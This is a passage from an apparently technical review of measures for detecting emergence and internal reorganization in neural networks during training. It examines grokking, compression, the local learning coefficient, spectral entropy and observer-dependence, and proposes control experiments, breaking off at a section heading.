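*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) models the delay before grokking in a network that can compute the right answer in several equivalent ways. Each of these ways speeds up progress towards generalization, so the delay gets shorter as their number grows. Weight decay spreads the weights across all of them instead of simplifying the representation. The redundancy here consists of duplicate mechanisms, not shared information, so it isn't directly comparable with O-information. But it suggests that a network may become more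 redundant in one sense as it generalizes.

#### The same circuit can look redundant or synergistic

The Fourier circuit for addition modulo 97 shows how both descriptions can be right. Without noise, the circuit's angle at any one frequency identifies the sum, so the angles at three frequencies all carry the same information. Their O-information is +6.6 bits. If we instead take the network's representations of a, b and a + b as the parts, the O-information is −6.6 bits.

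The formation of one circuit can therefore increase both redundancy and synergy, depending on which parts researchers measure. This might explain why both rose during the delayed emergence that Clauw and colleagues observed, although their Gaussian estimate would have missed the synergy among a, b and a + b. To test this fairly, researchers would have to choose the parts before training and use an estimate of O-information that can detect such synergy.

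## Compression and loss-landscape degeneracy

To measure synergy, researchers have to choose how to divide a network into parts. Two other measures avoid that choice by treating all the weights as a single object. One is the length of the shortest description of the weights that preserves the network's performance. The other is the local learning coefficient, which measures how tightly the data constrain the weights. Researchers use both to measure complexity, and they expect a network that has found a general rule to be simpler than one that has memorized its examples.

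### Kolmogorov complexity

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string, K(s), is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A short program can print a million 1s, but a program that prints a million random bits almost always has to include them in full, because they have no pattern.

Addition modulo 113 shows why this could distinguish memorization from generalization. A fifth of the addition table contains about 2,554 sums. A program that lists their answers needs about 6.8 bits (log₂ 113) for each, or about 17,400 bits. A program that adds the two numbers and takes the remainder is much shorter, and it also gives the right answers to the other 10,215 sums.

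No program can compute K for every string. If one could, a second program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity is above a billion bits. This second program would be far shorter than a billion bits, but it would print a string that no program that short can print, which is a contradiction.

*In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) lists two further limitations. K depends on the programming language, since a language with a built-in command for some object makes that object trivially simple. K also applies only to discrete objects, so anyone who uses it on a network's weights must first decide how to round them.

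Compression gives an upper bound on K, because a compressed file together with its decompressor is a program that prints the original. The bound can be very loose. *Algorithmic Information Dynamics of Persistent Patterns and Colliding Particles* (2018) points out that popular compressors such as gzip search for statistical repetition, so their results are closer to Shannon entropy than to K. For example, a short program can generate the digits of π, but these compressors can't exploit the rule behind the digits. The same problem could arise with the Fourier circuit for modular addition, which relies on tables of sines and cosines that a short program could generate.

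### Lossy compression during grokking

DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, used compression to track complexity through training. The main obstacle is that much of the random noise in a network's initial weights remains after training. When they compressed the raw weights with bzip2, a standard compression program, the compressed file size barely changed as the networks grokked.

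They therefore used lossy compression, which discards unimportant detail in the way that JPEG discards detail people can't see. The procedure has four steps:

1. Replace each weight matrix with a low-rank approximation if that takes fewer numbers. A 128 × 512 matrix has 65,536 entries, but an approximation of rank 10 takes only 10 × (128 + 512) = 6,400 numbers.
2. Round all the numbers to multiples of some spacing.
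3. Check that the training loss has changed by less than a tolerance ε.
4. Compress the result with bzip2 and record the file size.

An automated search tries many ranks and spacings and keeps the smallest file that passes the check. DeMoss and colleagues report compression ratios 30 to 40 times better than those of naive methods.

They adapted the idea from a 2014 study in which Scott Aaronson and co-authors simulated two liquids mixing and compressed a smoothed picture of them. The amount of smoothing in that study was arbitrary. In a network, the loss determines which details matter, although someone still has to choose ε, which was 1 in the main results. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a network that began certain of every right answer would still pass the check if the average probability it gave those answers fell to about 37%, since −ln 0.37 ≈ 1. The results had the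 same shape at other values of ε.

DeMoss and colleagues trained small transformers on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113. In networks with regularization, which discourages complicated weights, complexity rose as they memorized the training set and fell as they generalized. Networks without regularization memorized it but never generalized, and their complexity generally stayed high.

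The rise and fall in complexity fits Occam's razor, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of generalization, because regularization can simplify weights by itself. This is a particular concern with the team's own regularizer, which penalizes high-rank matrices and adds noise to the weights during training, directly encouraging the two kinds of compression that the team then measures. Every regularized network grokked, so the experiment also doesn't show whether complexity would have fallen in a regularized network that failed to generalize.

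A falling upper bound doesn't prove that K itself fell, because the compressor may have missed a simple description that existed earlier. The choice of compressor also affects the results. With rounding alone, the bounds were about twice as large, and they no longer visibly rose and fell in networks trained on addition and subtraction with ordinary weight decay.

The timing of the drop in complexity fits the removal of the memorized solution better than the growth of a new circuit. In the network that Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered, the Fourier circuit grew while the memorized solution was still present. A network with both should need a longer description than a network with only one, so its complexity should stay high until the memorized solution disappears.

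DeMoss and colleagues also use complexity to bound a network's error on new examples. With high probability, this error is at most the training error plus roughly √(K/2n), where K is the network's complexity in bits and n is the number of training examples. With 2,554 training sums, the added term is below 1 only if K is below about 5,100 bits. Their one-layer transformer has about 200,000 weights, so even one bit per weight would far exceed that limit. None of their networks was compressible enough for the bound to be meaningful.

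### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, developed mainly by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, studies models in which many different parameter settings compute the same function. Near a given solution, the volume of settings whose loss is within ε of the solution's loss scales roughly as ε^λ for small ε. The exponent λ is the *local learning coefficient* (LLC), and a lower value means a more degenerate solution.

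With a single weight w, the calculation is easy:

- If the loss is w², it stays below ε when |w| < ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. Lowering ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 shrinks the interval of acceptable weights from 0.2 to 0.02.
- If the loss is w⁴, it stays below ε when |w| < ε^(1/4), so λ is 1/4. The same change in ε shrinks the interval only from 0.63 to 0.2.
- If the weight has no effect on the loss, the interval doesn't shrink at all, and λ is 0.

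λ is d/2 when d weights each affect the loss quadratically and independently. Redundancy among the weights lowers λ. For example, if the loss is (u + v)², only the sum of the weights u and v matters, so λ is 1/2 instead of 1.

Curvature is the more familiar description of a loss landscape, but it depends on how the parameters are written. If we replace w with 10v, the loss w² becomes 100v², so the curvature is 100 times larger, while the exponent λ is still 1/2. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) note in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* that λ stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of coordinates. In this respect, λ is more observer-independent than effective information, which changes with the range of activations an experimenter chooses.

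The LLC (λ) is also closely related to compression. With n examples, weights need only be precise enough to keep the loss accurate to about 1/n, which takes about λ log₂ n bits. For a million examples, log₂ n is about 20, so a quadratic weight takes 10 bits, a quartic weight 5, and an unused weight none. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) prove in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* that there is a code whose length has this leading term.

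They then compared estimates of λ with compressibility in the Pythia language models, at sizes up to 6.9 billion parameters and at many checkpoints. Models with a higher estimated λ tended to tolerate less compression. For compression by rounding, the relationship was linear over much of training. The comparison is a useful check on the estimates because nobody knows the true λ of a large transformer. But agreement between two measures of complexity doesn't show that either one marks a reorganization.

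#### Estimating it

Nobody can calculate the volume directly for a real network, so researchers use sampling. They start from the trained weights and take many small steps that combine the gradient, random noise and a pull back towards the starting point. The estimate is nβ times the average increase in loss across the samples, where β controls how strongly the sampler favours low loss. For the loss w², samples with probability proportional to exp(−nβw²) have an average loss of 1/(2nβ), so the estimate is 1/2, the correct value.

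In a network, the measured value of λ depends on the step size, the noise and the strength of the pull. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) calls the measurement "extremely non-trivial". Strictly speaking, λ is defined only at a minimum of the loss, and a network usually isn't at one during training.

### Free energy and a sudden transition

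In Bayesian learning, each setting of the weights has a probability that changes as examples arrive. The total probability of the region around a solution is proportional to e^(−F), where F is its *free energy*. To leading order, F = nL + λ ln n, where L is the solution's average loss on the n examples. A solution can have low free energy because it is accurate (low L) or simple (low λ), and accuracy matters more as n grows.

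Suppose solution B's loss is 0.005 lower than solution A's, but its λ is 10 higher. B has the lower free energy once 0.005n exceeds 10 ln n.

| Examples (n) | Accuracy advantage of B, 0.005n | Simplicity advantage of A, 10 ln n | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50 | 92.1 | 2 × 10¹⁸ to 1 for A |
| 19,000 | 95 | 98.5 | 34 to 1 for A |
| 19,800 | 99 | 98.9 | About even |
| 21,000 | 105 | 99.5 | 240 to 1 for B |

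B takes over near 20,000 examples. The switch is abrupt although neither solution changes and the difference in loss stays the same, because the odds depend exponentially on the free energy. (The calculation leaves out smaller terms, including how probable each region was before any examples arrived.)

A transition like this need not match one in gradient training. It occurs as the number of examples grows, whereas grokking happens over training steps on a fixed set of examples. Bayesian learning also compares all regions at once, while gradient training follows one path from one starting point and may take a long time to reach the preferred region or never reach it.

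Grokking also differs in that the memorizing and generalizing solutions both have almost no training loss. The one with the lower λ therefore has the lower free energy at any number of examples, so there is no critical n at which the preference switches. If the generalizing solution has the lower λ, free energy can explain why it is preferable but not why the network takes so long to find it.

There is some evidence of a connection between Bayesian learning and gradient training. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 study of small autoencoders in which both switched rapidly between ways of encoding the data. Cullen and colleagues note that noisy gradient training can sometimes approximate Bayesian sampling, but describe a complete theoretical connection as an open problem.

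### Developmental stages in transformers

Hoogland and colleagues estimated λ throughout the training of two small transformers. The language model (LM) had two attention layers and about three million parameters. The regression model (LR), with about 50,000 parameters, received input-output pairs from an unknown linear rule and had to predict the output for a new input. They divided each training run into stages at the points where λ briefly levelled off, then looked for changes in structure and behaviour.

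| Stage | Training steps | Change inside the network | Change in performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | None described | Predicts the next token from the current one |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | Starts to use token positions | Learns common sequences of three or four tokens |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Heads that attend to the previous token develop | No separate change described |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form | Uses earlier text much better |
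| LM5 | After 17,000 | None found | None found |
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | None described | Learns the best prediction that ignores the examples |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | Some attention patterns become fixed near the end | Learns to use the examples |
| LR3 and LR4 | 40,000–320,000 | Many normalization weights fall to zero | Improves on typical inputs, gets worse on unusually large ones |
| LR5 | After 320,000 | None found | None found |

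LM4 coincides with the jump that Olsson and colleagues linked to induction heads. In LR2, the model also clearly improves at learning from examples. In LR3 and LR4, the model changes substantially inside while it continues to improve on typical inputs, so someone who tracked only the usual score would miss the internal change. No known change in structure or behaviour corresponds to the last stage of each run.

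This is good evidence that λ responds to some real internal changes. Measuring λ also required no prior knowledge of the circuits, unlike the progress measures of Nanda and colleagues. But Hoogland and colleagues looked for matching changes only after finding the stages, and with enough candidate metrics, at least one will probably change during any long stretch of training. Other training seeds gave similar stages, which makes the divisions themselves more credible.

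The boundaries don't always mark when a change begins. The heads that later form the induction circuit start to work together in LM2, before they measurably affect outputs or attention patterns. The method for finding boundaries also treats early and late training differently, because it uses the slope of λ against the logarithm of training time, which is the ordinary slope multiplied by the step number. With the same cutoff, the curve at step 100 can therefore be 100 times steeper than at step 10,000 and still count as level. For a related reason, *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* argues that transitions are more convincing when they are visible in raw training steps.

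λ fell during LM3, LR3 and LR4. In the regression model, this may be partly because the zeroed normalization weights made many other parameters irrelevant. Hoogland and colleagues have no full explanation for these falls and point out that the standard free-energy transition, as in the worked example, goes from a lower λ to a higher one.

### Grokking as competing basins

Cullen and colleagues describe grokking as a move from a memorizing basin, a region of low training loss with a high λ, to a generalizing basin with a lower λ. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 1,024 neurons on addition modulo 53, using 100 random seeds.

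On average, the estimated λ rose to a peak before generalization and then fell while accuracy on unseen sums increased. Training accuracy hardly changed in this period. The estimates use only the training data, so they can't just be another measure of test accuracy. The total curvature of the loss followed λ closely until the network had generalized. After that, curvature rose while λ continued to fall and then levelled off, which suggests that λ captures information curvature doesn't.

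Cullen and colleagues also derive formulas for λ, but these don't predict the fall. For this network, the formula for memorization gives at most ½ × 53 × 1,024 = 27,136. The general formula for the later solution gives ½ × 1,024 × (3 × 53 − 1) = 80,896, about three times as high. One reason is that the memorization formula holds the first layer fixed and counts only the output layer, while the later one counts both.

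The later formula also gives a reference value for networks whose neurons all do different things, and λ is lower if some neurons are redundant. λ would fall below the memorization limit only if the 1,024 neurons acted like 343 or fewer. The evidence for a fall in λ therefore comes from the estimates, not from the theory.

### Spectral entropy

*Spectral entropy*, one of two detectors in this section that don't measure the complexity of the weights, measures how evenly a layer's activity is spread over different directions. In *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) calculate the variance of the activations along each of their d principal directions, divide each variance by the total to get shares pₖ, and define H̃ = −Σ pₖ log pₖ / log d. H̃ is 1 if all directions have equal variance and 0 if one direction has all of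 it. If two of four directions each have half the variance, H̃ is log 2 / log 4 = 0.5.

In ten one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 97, H̃ fell from about 0.78 to an average of 0.609 as the networks moved from memorization to generalization. With 128 directions, this is like going from 44 equally active directions to 19. As H̃ fell, the activations increasingly matched the Fourier patterns that the task requires.

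Across networks, H̃ averaged 0.609 when test accuracy reached 99%, with individual values ranging from 0.584 to 0.654. Some networks must therefore have generalized while H̃ was still above 0.609, although Truong and colleagues describe that value as a critical threshold that H̃ crosses before every network generalizes. The reported lead of 1,020 steps refers to a different event, a fall in H̃ of more than 0.05 within a short window. On a second task, combining permutations of five objects, this fall came before generalization in only five of ten runs.

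They also tried to prevent the collapse by mixing 10% of another example's activations into each example during training. This delayed generalization by about 5,000 steps, from an average of 14,360. When they also kept the weights the same size as in normal training, the delay was about 8,300 steps. Two of the 30 networks in this last condition neither generalized nor crossed the threshold.

The intervention shows that disturbing the activations slows grokking, but not that entropy is the cause. Mixing in unrelated examples multiplies the variance in every direction by about the same factor (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82), which leaves H̃ unchanged. Any effect on H̃ must therefore come from how the mixing changes training. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that side effects, such as altered gradients, could explain the delay.

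H̃ also produced a clear false alarm. In a simpler network without attention, trained on addition modulo 41, H̃ fell from 0.76 to 0.15, but accuracy on unseen sums stayed near zero for 80,000 steps.

*Logic Before Language* (Li et al., 2026) uses similar measures to divide language model pretraining into a warm-up phase, an "entropy-seeking" phase and a "compression-seeking" phase.

### Distances between output distributions

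Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, compare a model's output probabilities before and after each point in training. They average the probabilities over several checkpoints on each side and calculate the distance between the two averages. One such distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. If a model that answers only "yes" or "no" answers "yes" with probability 0.5 before some point and 0.9 after it, the distance is ½(0.4 + 0.4) = 0.4. They count a peak in the distance as a transition.

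The method requires choosing a prompt, how much text to generate, and how many checkpoints to average, but it does not need correct answers or a scoring rule. In Pythia models, some transitions appeared across many prompts and coincided with rapid changes in the weights, but transitions also occurred at different times for different prompts.

A peak may have a trivial cause. Arnold and colleagues also applied the method to finished models, prompting them with a number and varying that number instead of the checkpoint. Pythia models showed a peak between 2020 and 2021, probably because their tokenizer encodes 2020 as one token and 2021 as two.

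### Do these measures detect emergence or only change?

An output distance responds to any change in behaviour, so it would peak whether a model suddenly learned to add or suddenly forgot how. Changes in activations are no more specific. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) reports that Pythia-1B's accuracy on grammar tests rose from about 50% to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens, while its activations changed markedly. But in OLMo-1B, the activations kept changing until 3 trillion tokens, although accuracy had mostly levelled off after 33 billion.

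A fall in description length or λ is closer to the definition of an internal reorganization, because it suggests that a simpler description of the weights has become accurate. But it can also have less interesting causes, such as a weight penalty strong enough to drive every weight to zero, which would leave a very simple network that has learned nothing.

The *minimum description length* principle, which DeMoss and colleagues use, avoids this mistake by adding the length of the model to the length of the data encoded with the model's help. For the 2,554 sums, a network that has learned nothing leaves all 17,400 bits of answers to encode, while a lookup table moves those same bits into the model. Only a general rule makes the total much smaller. But current methods can't bring a network's compressed length close to that of an ideal program.

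The most direct test of whether such measures follow a mechanism comes from Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They studied how Pythia-1B learns to close nested brackets, a skill it acquires gradually and only partly. They first used interventions to identify a circuit of 26 components. When they removed the directions the circuit uses to track open brackets, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random directions had little effect.

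Ji and colleagues then measured the loss landscape around each of the model's 144 components at all 154 checkpoints. A component's total curvature tended to change along with the effect of removing that component, with a median correlation of 0.51. But the correlation was still 0.50 when they used the typical effect of removing a component instead of that component's own, so curvature mostly followed a trend shared by the whole model.

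They also counted the directions in which the data constrain each component, which is close to what λ measures. The curvatures fall off gradually, so this count has no natural cutoff, and making it 100 times more sensitive increased it about 16-fold. In a model of this size, standard sampling moved the weights by several times their typical size and changed the model's predictions, so its estimates did not describe the immediate surroundings of the solution. Another estimate, made with smaller steps, ranked the components of the finished model much as interventions did (a correlation of 0.64), but the correlation fell to 0.16 on brackets in natural text.

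During training, changes in the count followed changes in causal importance fairly well for components outside the circuit (0.47) but hardly at all for those inside it (0.09). Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component becomes more important mainly by having a stronger effect along directions that the data already constrain. This increases the curvature without adding directions to the count, so λ can miss the growth of a circuit that has already begun to form.

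## The choices that remain with the observer, and the controls they require

The formal measures do not depend on an observer's expectations or on a task score, although two of them use the training loss. The researcher must still choose part of the description, and that part differs from measure to measure.

| Measure | Parts and states | Timescale | Target | Distribution of inputs | Redundancy function | Estimator |
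|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical complexity | Alphabet of symbols | Time step | None (covers the whole future) | Inputs used for the recording | None | History length, rule for merging states |
| Effective information | States and their groupings | Length of a step | Next state | Equal odds over a chosen range | None | Bins, transition matrix |
| O-information | Variables | None | None | Inputs used for the recording | None | Gaussian formula, bins or other |
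| Rosas's causal emergence | Parts, and a macro variable for Ψ | Delay between present and future | Future of the parts or of the macro variable | Inputs used for the recording | Needed, except for Ψ | Gaussian formula, bins or other |
| Compressed description length | Rounding of the weights | None | Training loss, within a tolerance | Training data | None | Compressor |
| Local learning coefficient | None | None | Training loss | Training data | None | Step size, noise and pull of the sampler |

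Researchers can often justify these choices. For example, it is reasonable to treat all input pairs in modular addition as equally likely. But someone who can pick from three kinds of part, three delays, two redundancy functions and two estimators has 36 possible analyses. If each had an independent 5% chance of showing a spurious transition, at least one would do so 84% of the time. The real figure is lower because analyses of the same network overlap, but researchers still have good reason to fix their choices before looking at the training curve.

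### How a rotation creates synergy

The choice of parts can change a result even when the system stays the same. Suppose two neurons have activations X₁ and X₂, and a later neuron computes Y = X₁ + noise. X₁, X₂ and the noise are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. For such variables, mutual information is −½ log₂(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation. X₁ accounts for half of Y's variance, so ρ² is ½ and X₁ provides 0.5 bits of information about Y, while X₂ provides none. Under the minimum-mutual-information rule, redundancy and synergy are both 0.

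Turning the axes by 45 degrees describes the same two activations as Z₁ = (X₁ + X₂)/√2 and Z₂ = (X₁ − X₂)/√2. These are also independent with a variance of 1. Together they determine X₁ and X₂, so they still give 0.5 bits about Y. But each new axis alone accounts for a quarter of Y's variance and gives −½ log₂(¾) = 0.21 bits. Under the rule, those 0.21 bits are redundant and the other 0.29 bits are synergy.

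The redundancy function causes part of the problem. As Riedl and Rosas point out, the minimum rule can give nonzero redundancy for uncorrelated sources, and Z₁ and Z₂ are uncorrelated. But a different function wouldn't solve the problem, because as long as no part can be negative, synergy must be exactly 0 for the original axes and at least 0.085 bits for the rotated ones. O-information, which needs no redundancy function, falls from 0 to −0.085 bits under the same rotation.

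### Networks have no single correct description

The example matters because several changes to a network's weights have no effect on what it computes:

- Permutation: a researcher can swap two hidden neurons, together with their incoming and outgoing weights. A layer of 250 neurons has 250! equivalent orderings. Measures that treat all neurons alike give the same value for each, but an analysis that groups neurons by their position in the list may not.
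- Rescaling: a ReLU neuron outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Multiplying its incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the next layer's input unchanged. Mutual information, O-information and the true local learning coefficient (λ) also stay the same. The size of the weights and the spectral entropy can change, and so can effective information if the researcher still draws activations from the old range. Estimates of λ can change too, because the sampler's steps don't adapt to the new scale.
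- Rotation: a researcher can rotate the residual stream that a transformer's layers share and adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it. The outputs stay the same, provided that the normalization steps treat all directions alike.

Synergy between single coordinates of the residual stream is therefore as arbitrary as in the example above. Hidden neurons are a better choice of parts, because a ReLU acts on each neuron separately and a rotation would change what the layer computes. Attention heads are also reasonable parts, since each computes its own attention pattern.

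These symmetries provide a test that takes little compute. A researcher can take a single checkpoint, apply random permutations, rescalings and rotations, and recompute the measure each time. Any spread in the results comes from how the network is described. If the spread is as large as the measure's change over training, the training curve is not evidence of a change in the network.

### Can a measure be independent of the observer?

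Barnett and Seth (2021), in *Dynamical independence*, propose a measure that doesn't depend on the axes. They call a macro variable Y dynamically independent of the micro state X if adding X's past to Y's own past doesn't improve predictions of Y. This is the informational closure of Rosas and colleagues, but Barnett and Seth also measure how far a variable falls short of it, using *dynamical dependence*, which is H(Y now | past of Y) − H(Y now | past of Y and X).

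For the counter on its ring of six squares, the odd/even grouping has a dynamical dependence of 0. For the low/high grouping, an observer who has recorded only the groups has an average of 0.79 bits of uncertainty about the next group. Knowing the exact square reduces this to 0.67 bits, so the dependence is 0.12 bits. The formula treats the micro state as a whole, so any reversible relabelling of the micro or macro states leaves the value unchanged. For example, describing the two neurons by Z₁ and Z₂ instead of X₁ and X₂ would not affect it.

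The observer still has to choose the boundary between the system and its environment, which Barnett and Seth take as given, as well as the scale and the family of coarse-grainings to search. Their worked cases use only linear coarse-grainings, which they warn may miss the natural variables of a nonlinear system. For a deterministic system with discrete states, the observer also has to choose the distribution of starting states. If a deterministic system's states are real numbers, as in a frozen neural network, the formula fails because the quantity becomes infinite. One remedy they suggest is to add noise and study what happens as it shrinks towards zero.

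Low dependence isn't a sign of organization either. Barnett and Seth expect even an arbitrary linear system to have perfectly independent macro variables at every scale, if its next state depends only on its present state. Such a system can be split into patterns that each evolve separately. An untrained network might therefore show low dependence too. A dynamically independent variable may also be unpredictable noise. Barnett and Seth conclude that emergence belongs to particular "ways of looking" at a system, and that a macro process seems autonomous only to an observer who can't see the micro dynamics.

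#### Real patterns

In *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean*, Carroll and Parola (2024) treat the map from micro to macro as the objective part of emergence. A macro theory emerges if coarse-graining the present state and then applying the macro law gives the same result as applying the micro law and then coarse-graining. This definition doesn't require anyone to be surprised, and in place of novelty they use the length of the shortest program that computes the map. A short formula gives the centre of mass of a planet's particles, but a glider, a pattern that travels across the grid in Conway's Game of Life, can hardly be defined more briefly than by listing the states of its cells.

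They also offer a standard for choosing parts. If the parts stopped interacting, each part's own state should be enough to determine what it does next. A particle's position and momentum together meet this standard, but its position alone doesn't. The standard is hard to apply to a feedforward network, because a neuron cut off from other neurons does nothing.

Carroll and Parola require the map to stay fixed over time, since otherwise someone could keep adjusting it to fit whatever the system did. The same problem can arise in studies of training. Rajpal and Goodman, for example, defined a new macro variable at every epoch, so a change in the map can look like a change in the network. One check is to apply the final map to earlier checkpoints, as Nanda and colleagues did when they used the finished network's Fourier frequencies to track its progress.

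Carroll and Parola borrow the term "real patterns" from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. To predict the Earth's orbit, we can discard nearly everything about its particles and keep only the position and momentum of its centre of mass. Most other ways of discarding information would ruin the prediction, so the success of this one is a fact about the system. Observers can choose which pattern to look for, but their choice doesn't make it predictive. This is a good answer to the worry that macro descriptions are arbitrary, but it doesn't yet provide a measure, because Carroll and Parola leave open when such patterns exist and how to quantify them.

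#### Independence only in the limit

In *Emergence and algorithmic information dynamics of systems and observers*, Felipe Abrahão and Hector Zenil model observation as an interaction in which the system and the observer disturb each other. The observer is itself a system that can compute and has a formal theory. They show that the emergence of algorithmic information is robust to the choice of programming language and measurement method, to errors in observation, and to the computing resources needed for processing. It still depends on the observer's theory, so the same behaviour can be emergent for one observer and derivable for another. They call this *observer-dependent emergence*.

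The dependence on the observer disappears if emergent information grows fast enough and without limit. An observer may be able to explain any finite stretch of the system's behaviour, but every possible theory eventually fails. Abrahão and Zenil call this *asymptotically observer-independent emergence*, and prove that it is the strongest form a formal theory can attain for the systems they study, which are deterministic and discrete or at least computable. A training run and a comparison of eight model sizes are both finite, so their result can't determine, independently of the observer, whether a single jump is emergent.

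#### Observers with a computing budget

Another option is to include the observer in the definition, as *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) does by giving the observer a time limit. Among the programs that can model the data within that limit, the paper selects the one that minimizes the length of the program plus the length of the data encoded with it. *Epiplexity* is the length of that program, and represents the structure an observer with this time limit can find. The length of the encoded data represents what looks random to that observer.

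For example, a pseudorandom number generator turns a short seed into a long sequence. An observer with unlimited time could work out the seed, but under standard cryptographic assumptions, an observer with realistic time limits finds almost no structure in the sequence.

Finzi and colleagues also define emergence by comparing two observers with different compute budgets. Both must find about the same amount of structure in a single step of the system. Over many steps, the observer with the smaller budget must find more, by a margin that grows without limit as the system gets larger. In the Game of Life, the observer with the larger budget can simulate every step, while the other has to learn about gliders and their collisions. Finzi and colleagues haven't proved that the Game of Life meets this definition.

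They tested the idea on a simpler system, a row of on/off cells in which each cell's next state depends on its current state and those of its two neighbours. They trained transformers to predict the row after many steps of one such rule, rule 54. At low compute budgets, the best models predicted the final row directly, and epiplexity at first rose with compute, probably because the models learned more of the moving patterns. Above a certain budget, a model that worked through the intermediate steps became the better choice, and epiplexity dropped abruptly, probably because this model had learned the simple underlying rule.

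The measure of complexity changed abruptly even though the row of cells followed the same rule throughout. The drop occurs where the best choice switches from one type of model to another. A researcher who plots the compressed size of the best available model against compute could mistake such a switch for a reorganization within a single network.

Even after the observer states a budget, epiplexity depends on another choice, the order of the data. In records of chess games, Finzi and colleagues found more epiplexity when the final board came before the moves than when it came after.

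#### Emergence relative to stated choices

In *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, Liu and Zhang (2026) accept that emergence depends on the observer and try to make that dependence explicit. They use category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes objects through the arrows between them. They treat a description of a system as a category and a coarse-graining as a functor, a map that preserves how the arrows combine. A coarse-graining shows emergence if it belongs to an allowed class, does more than rename things, and improves a chosen attribute. Once the observer has fixed the coarse-graining, the attribute and the allowed class, anyone can check whether these conditions hold.

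In one of Liu and Zhang's examples, the result depends on which attribute the observer chooses. They reduced an irregular polygon from 81 corners to nine by averaging each group of nine neighbouring corners. Its distance from perfect rotational symmetry rose from 7.163 to 7.843, while its distance from dihedral symmetry, which includes reflections, fell from 0.531 to 0.042. Liu and Zhang require both distances to fall, so they find no emergence, but an observer who had chosen only dihedral symmetry would have found it.

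Liu and Zhang also consider picking the coarse-graining that maximizes the attribute. This replaces an arbitrary choice with a shared rule, but the result still depends on the attribute and on which coarse-grainings are allowed. Several coarse-grainings may also tie for the maximum, or the best one may still score worse than the micro description. They warn that without independent reasons for choosing the attribute and the allowed coarse-grainings, meeting the criterion could mean only that a preferred description scores better on a preferred measure.

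Applying any of these proposals to a finite network requires someone to first choose a family of maps, a theory, a budget or an attribute, so complete observer-independence seems out of reach. A more realistic goal is a result that other researchers can reproduce from stated choices and that still holds when those choices are reasonably changed.

### Climbing the evidential ladder

A reproducible result can still measure the wrong thing. The average size of a network's weights is easy to reproduce, and rescoring the outputs doesn't affect it, but it isn't a measure of reorganization. Riedl and Rosas rank the evidence for claims about synergy and emergence on a ladder with five rungs:

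1. Detection: the measure gives a positive result.
2. Localization: researchers know which parts are responsible.
3. Causal identification: experiments show that those parts matter.
4. Control: researchers can use them to change what the system does.
5. Prediction: the account correctly predicts new results.

Riedl and Rosas credit the work of Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues on the synergistic core in language models with reaching the first four rungs, and they count the training of synergistic heads as control. They list only conjectures for the fifth. The evidence for the third rung is also weaker than their list suggests, because the experiments didn't separate synergy from depth.

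Each rung of the ladder adds evidence about a system in which the measure has already given a positive result. None requires a negative result where nothing has reorganized, so the ladder can't rule out a measure that is always positive. Riedl and Rosas ask for null models elsewhere in their guidelines, but these mainly guard against errors in estimating synergy. To test whether a measure tracks reorganization, researchers also need control experiments on training itself.

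| Control | What researchers do | What a good measure should show |
|---|---|---|
| Known artifact | Create a jump without a reorganization | No transition at the jump |
| Failed runs | Compare seeds with identical settings | A signal only in runs that generalize |
| Shuffled answers | Train on a table that has no rule | Memorization only |
| Shuffled recordings | Break the link between sources and target | A value near zero |
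| Weight size | Rescale a checkpoint's weights | No change |
| Other bases and estimators | Repeat the analysis | The same timing and direction |
| Interventions | Remove or block the suspected mechanism | A matching change in the measure |

### Controls that should give no signal

#### A known artifact

In the image networks of Schaeffer and colleagues, the apparent jump came from an error cutoff. Moving the cutoff moves the jump to a different network size without changing the networks. If a researcher computes a measure for every size and finds a "matching" transition wherever the cutoff puts the jump, the researcher's rule for what counts as a match is faulty.

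This control has a weakness, because nobody has shown that those networks don't reorganize. Researchers could build a cleaner artifact from a finished language model by multiplying its final output scores by a factor that grows steadily from near zero, which leaves every earlier layer unchanged. If the model samples each token from its probabilities, the probability of the right token rises smoothly on questions it can answer, but exact-match accuracy on ten-token answers still climbs steeply, as in the p¹⁰ example.

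Measures of hidden activations pass this test automatically, so it is mainly useful for measures of the outputs or the loss. An output distance would respond, and estimates of λ might too. The image networks are a harder test for measures of activations, because their activations do differ from one size to the next.

#### Runs that never generalize

Runs that differ only in their random seed are the best source of matched failures, but a handful of them isn't enough. Only one of the five two-layer networks that Manir and Rupa trained failed to generalize, so a measure unrelated to generalization would have a 1 in 5 chance of giving that network the lowest value. With five successes and five failures, such a measure would have only a 1 in 252 chance of separating the two groups perfectly in the predicted direction.

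Researchers should compare successful and failed runs at the same training step, before test accuracy rises in the successful ones. Otherwise the measure may only reflect the improved outputs. Failed runs can also reveal false alarms. For example, Truong and colleagues saw spectral entropy collapse in a network whose accuracy on unseen sums stayed near zero.

#### Shuffled data

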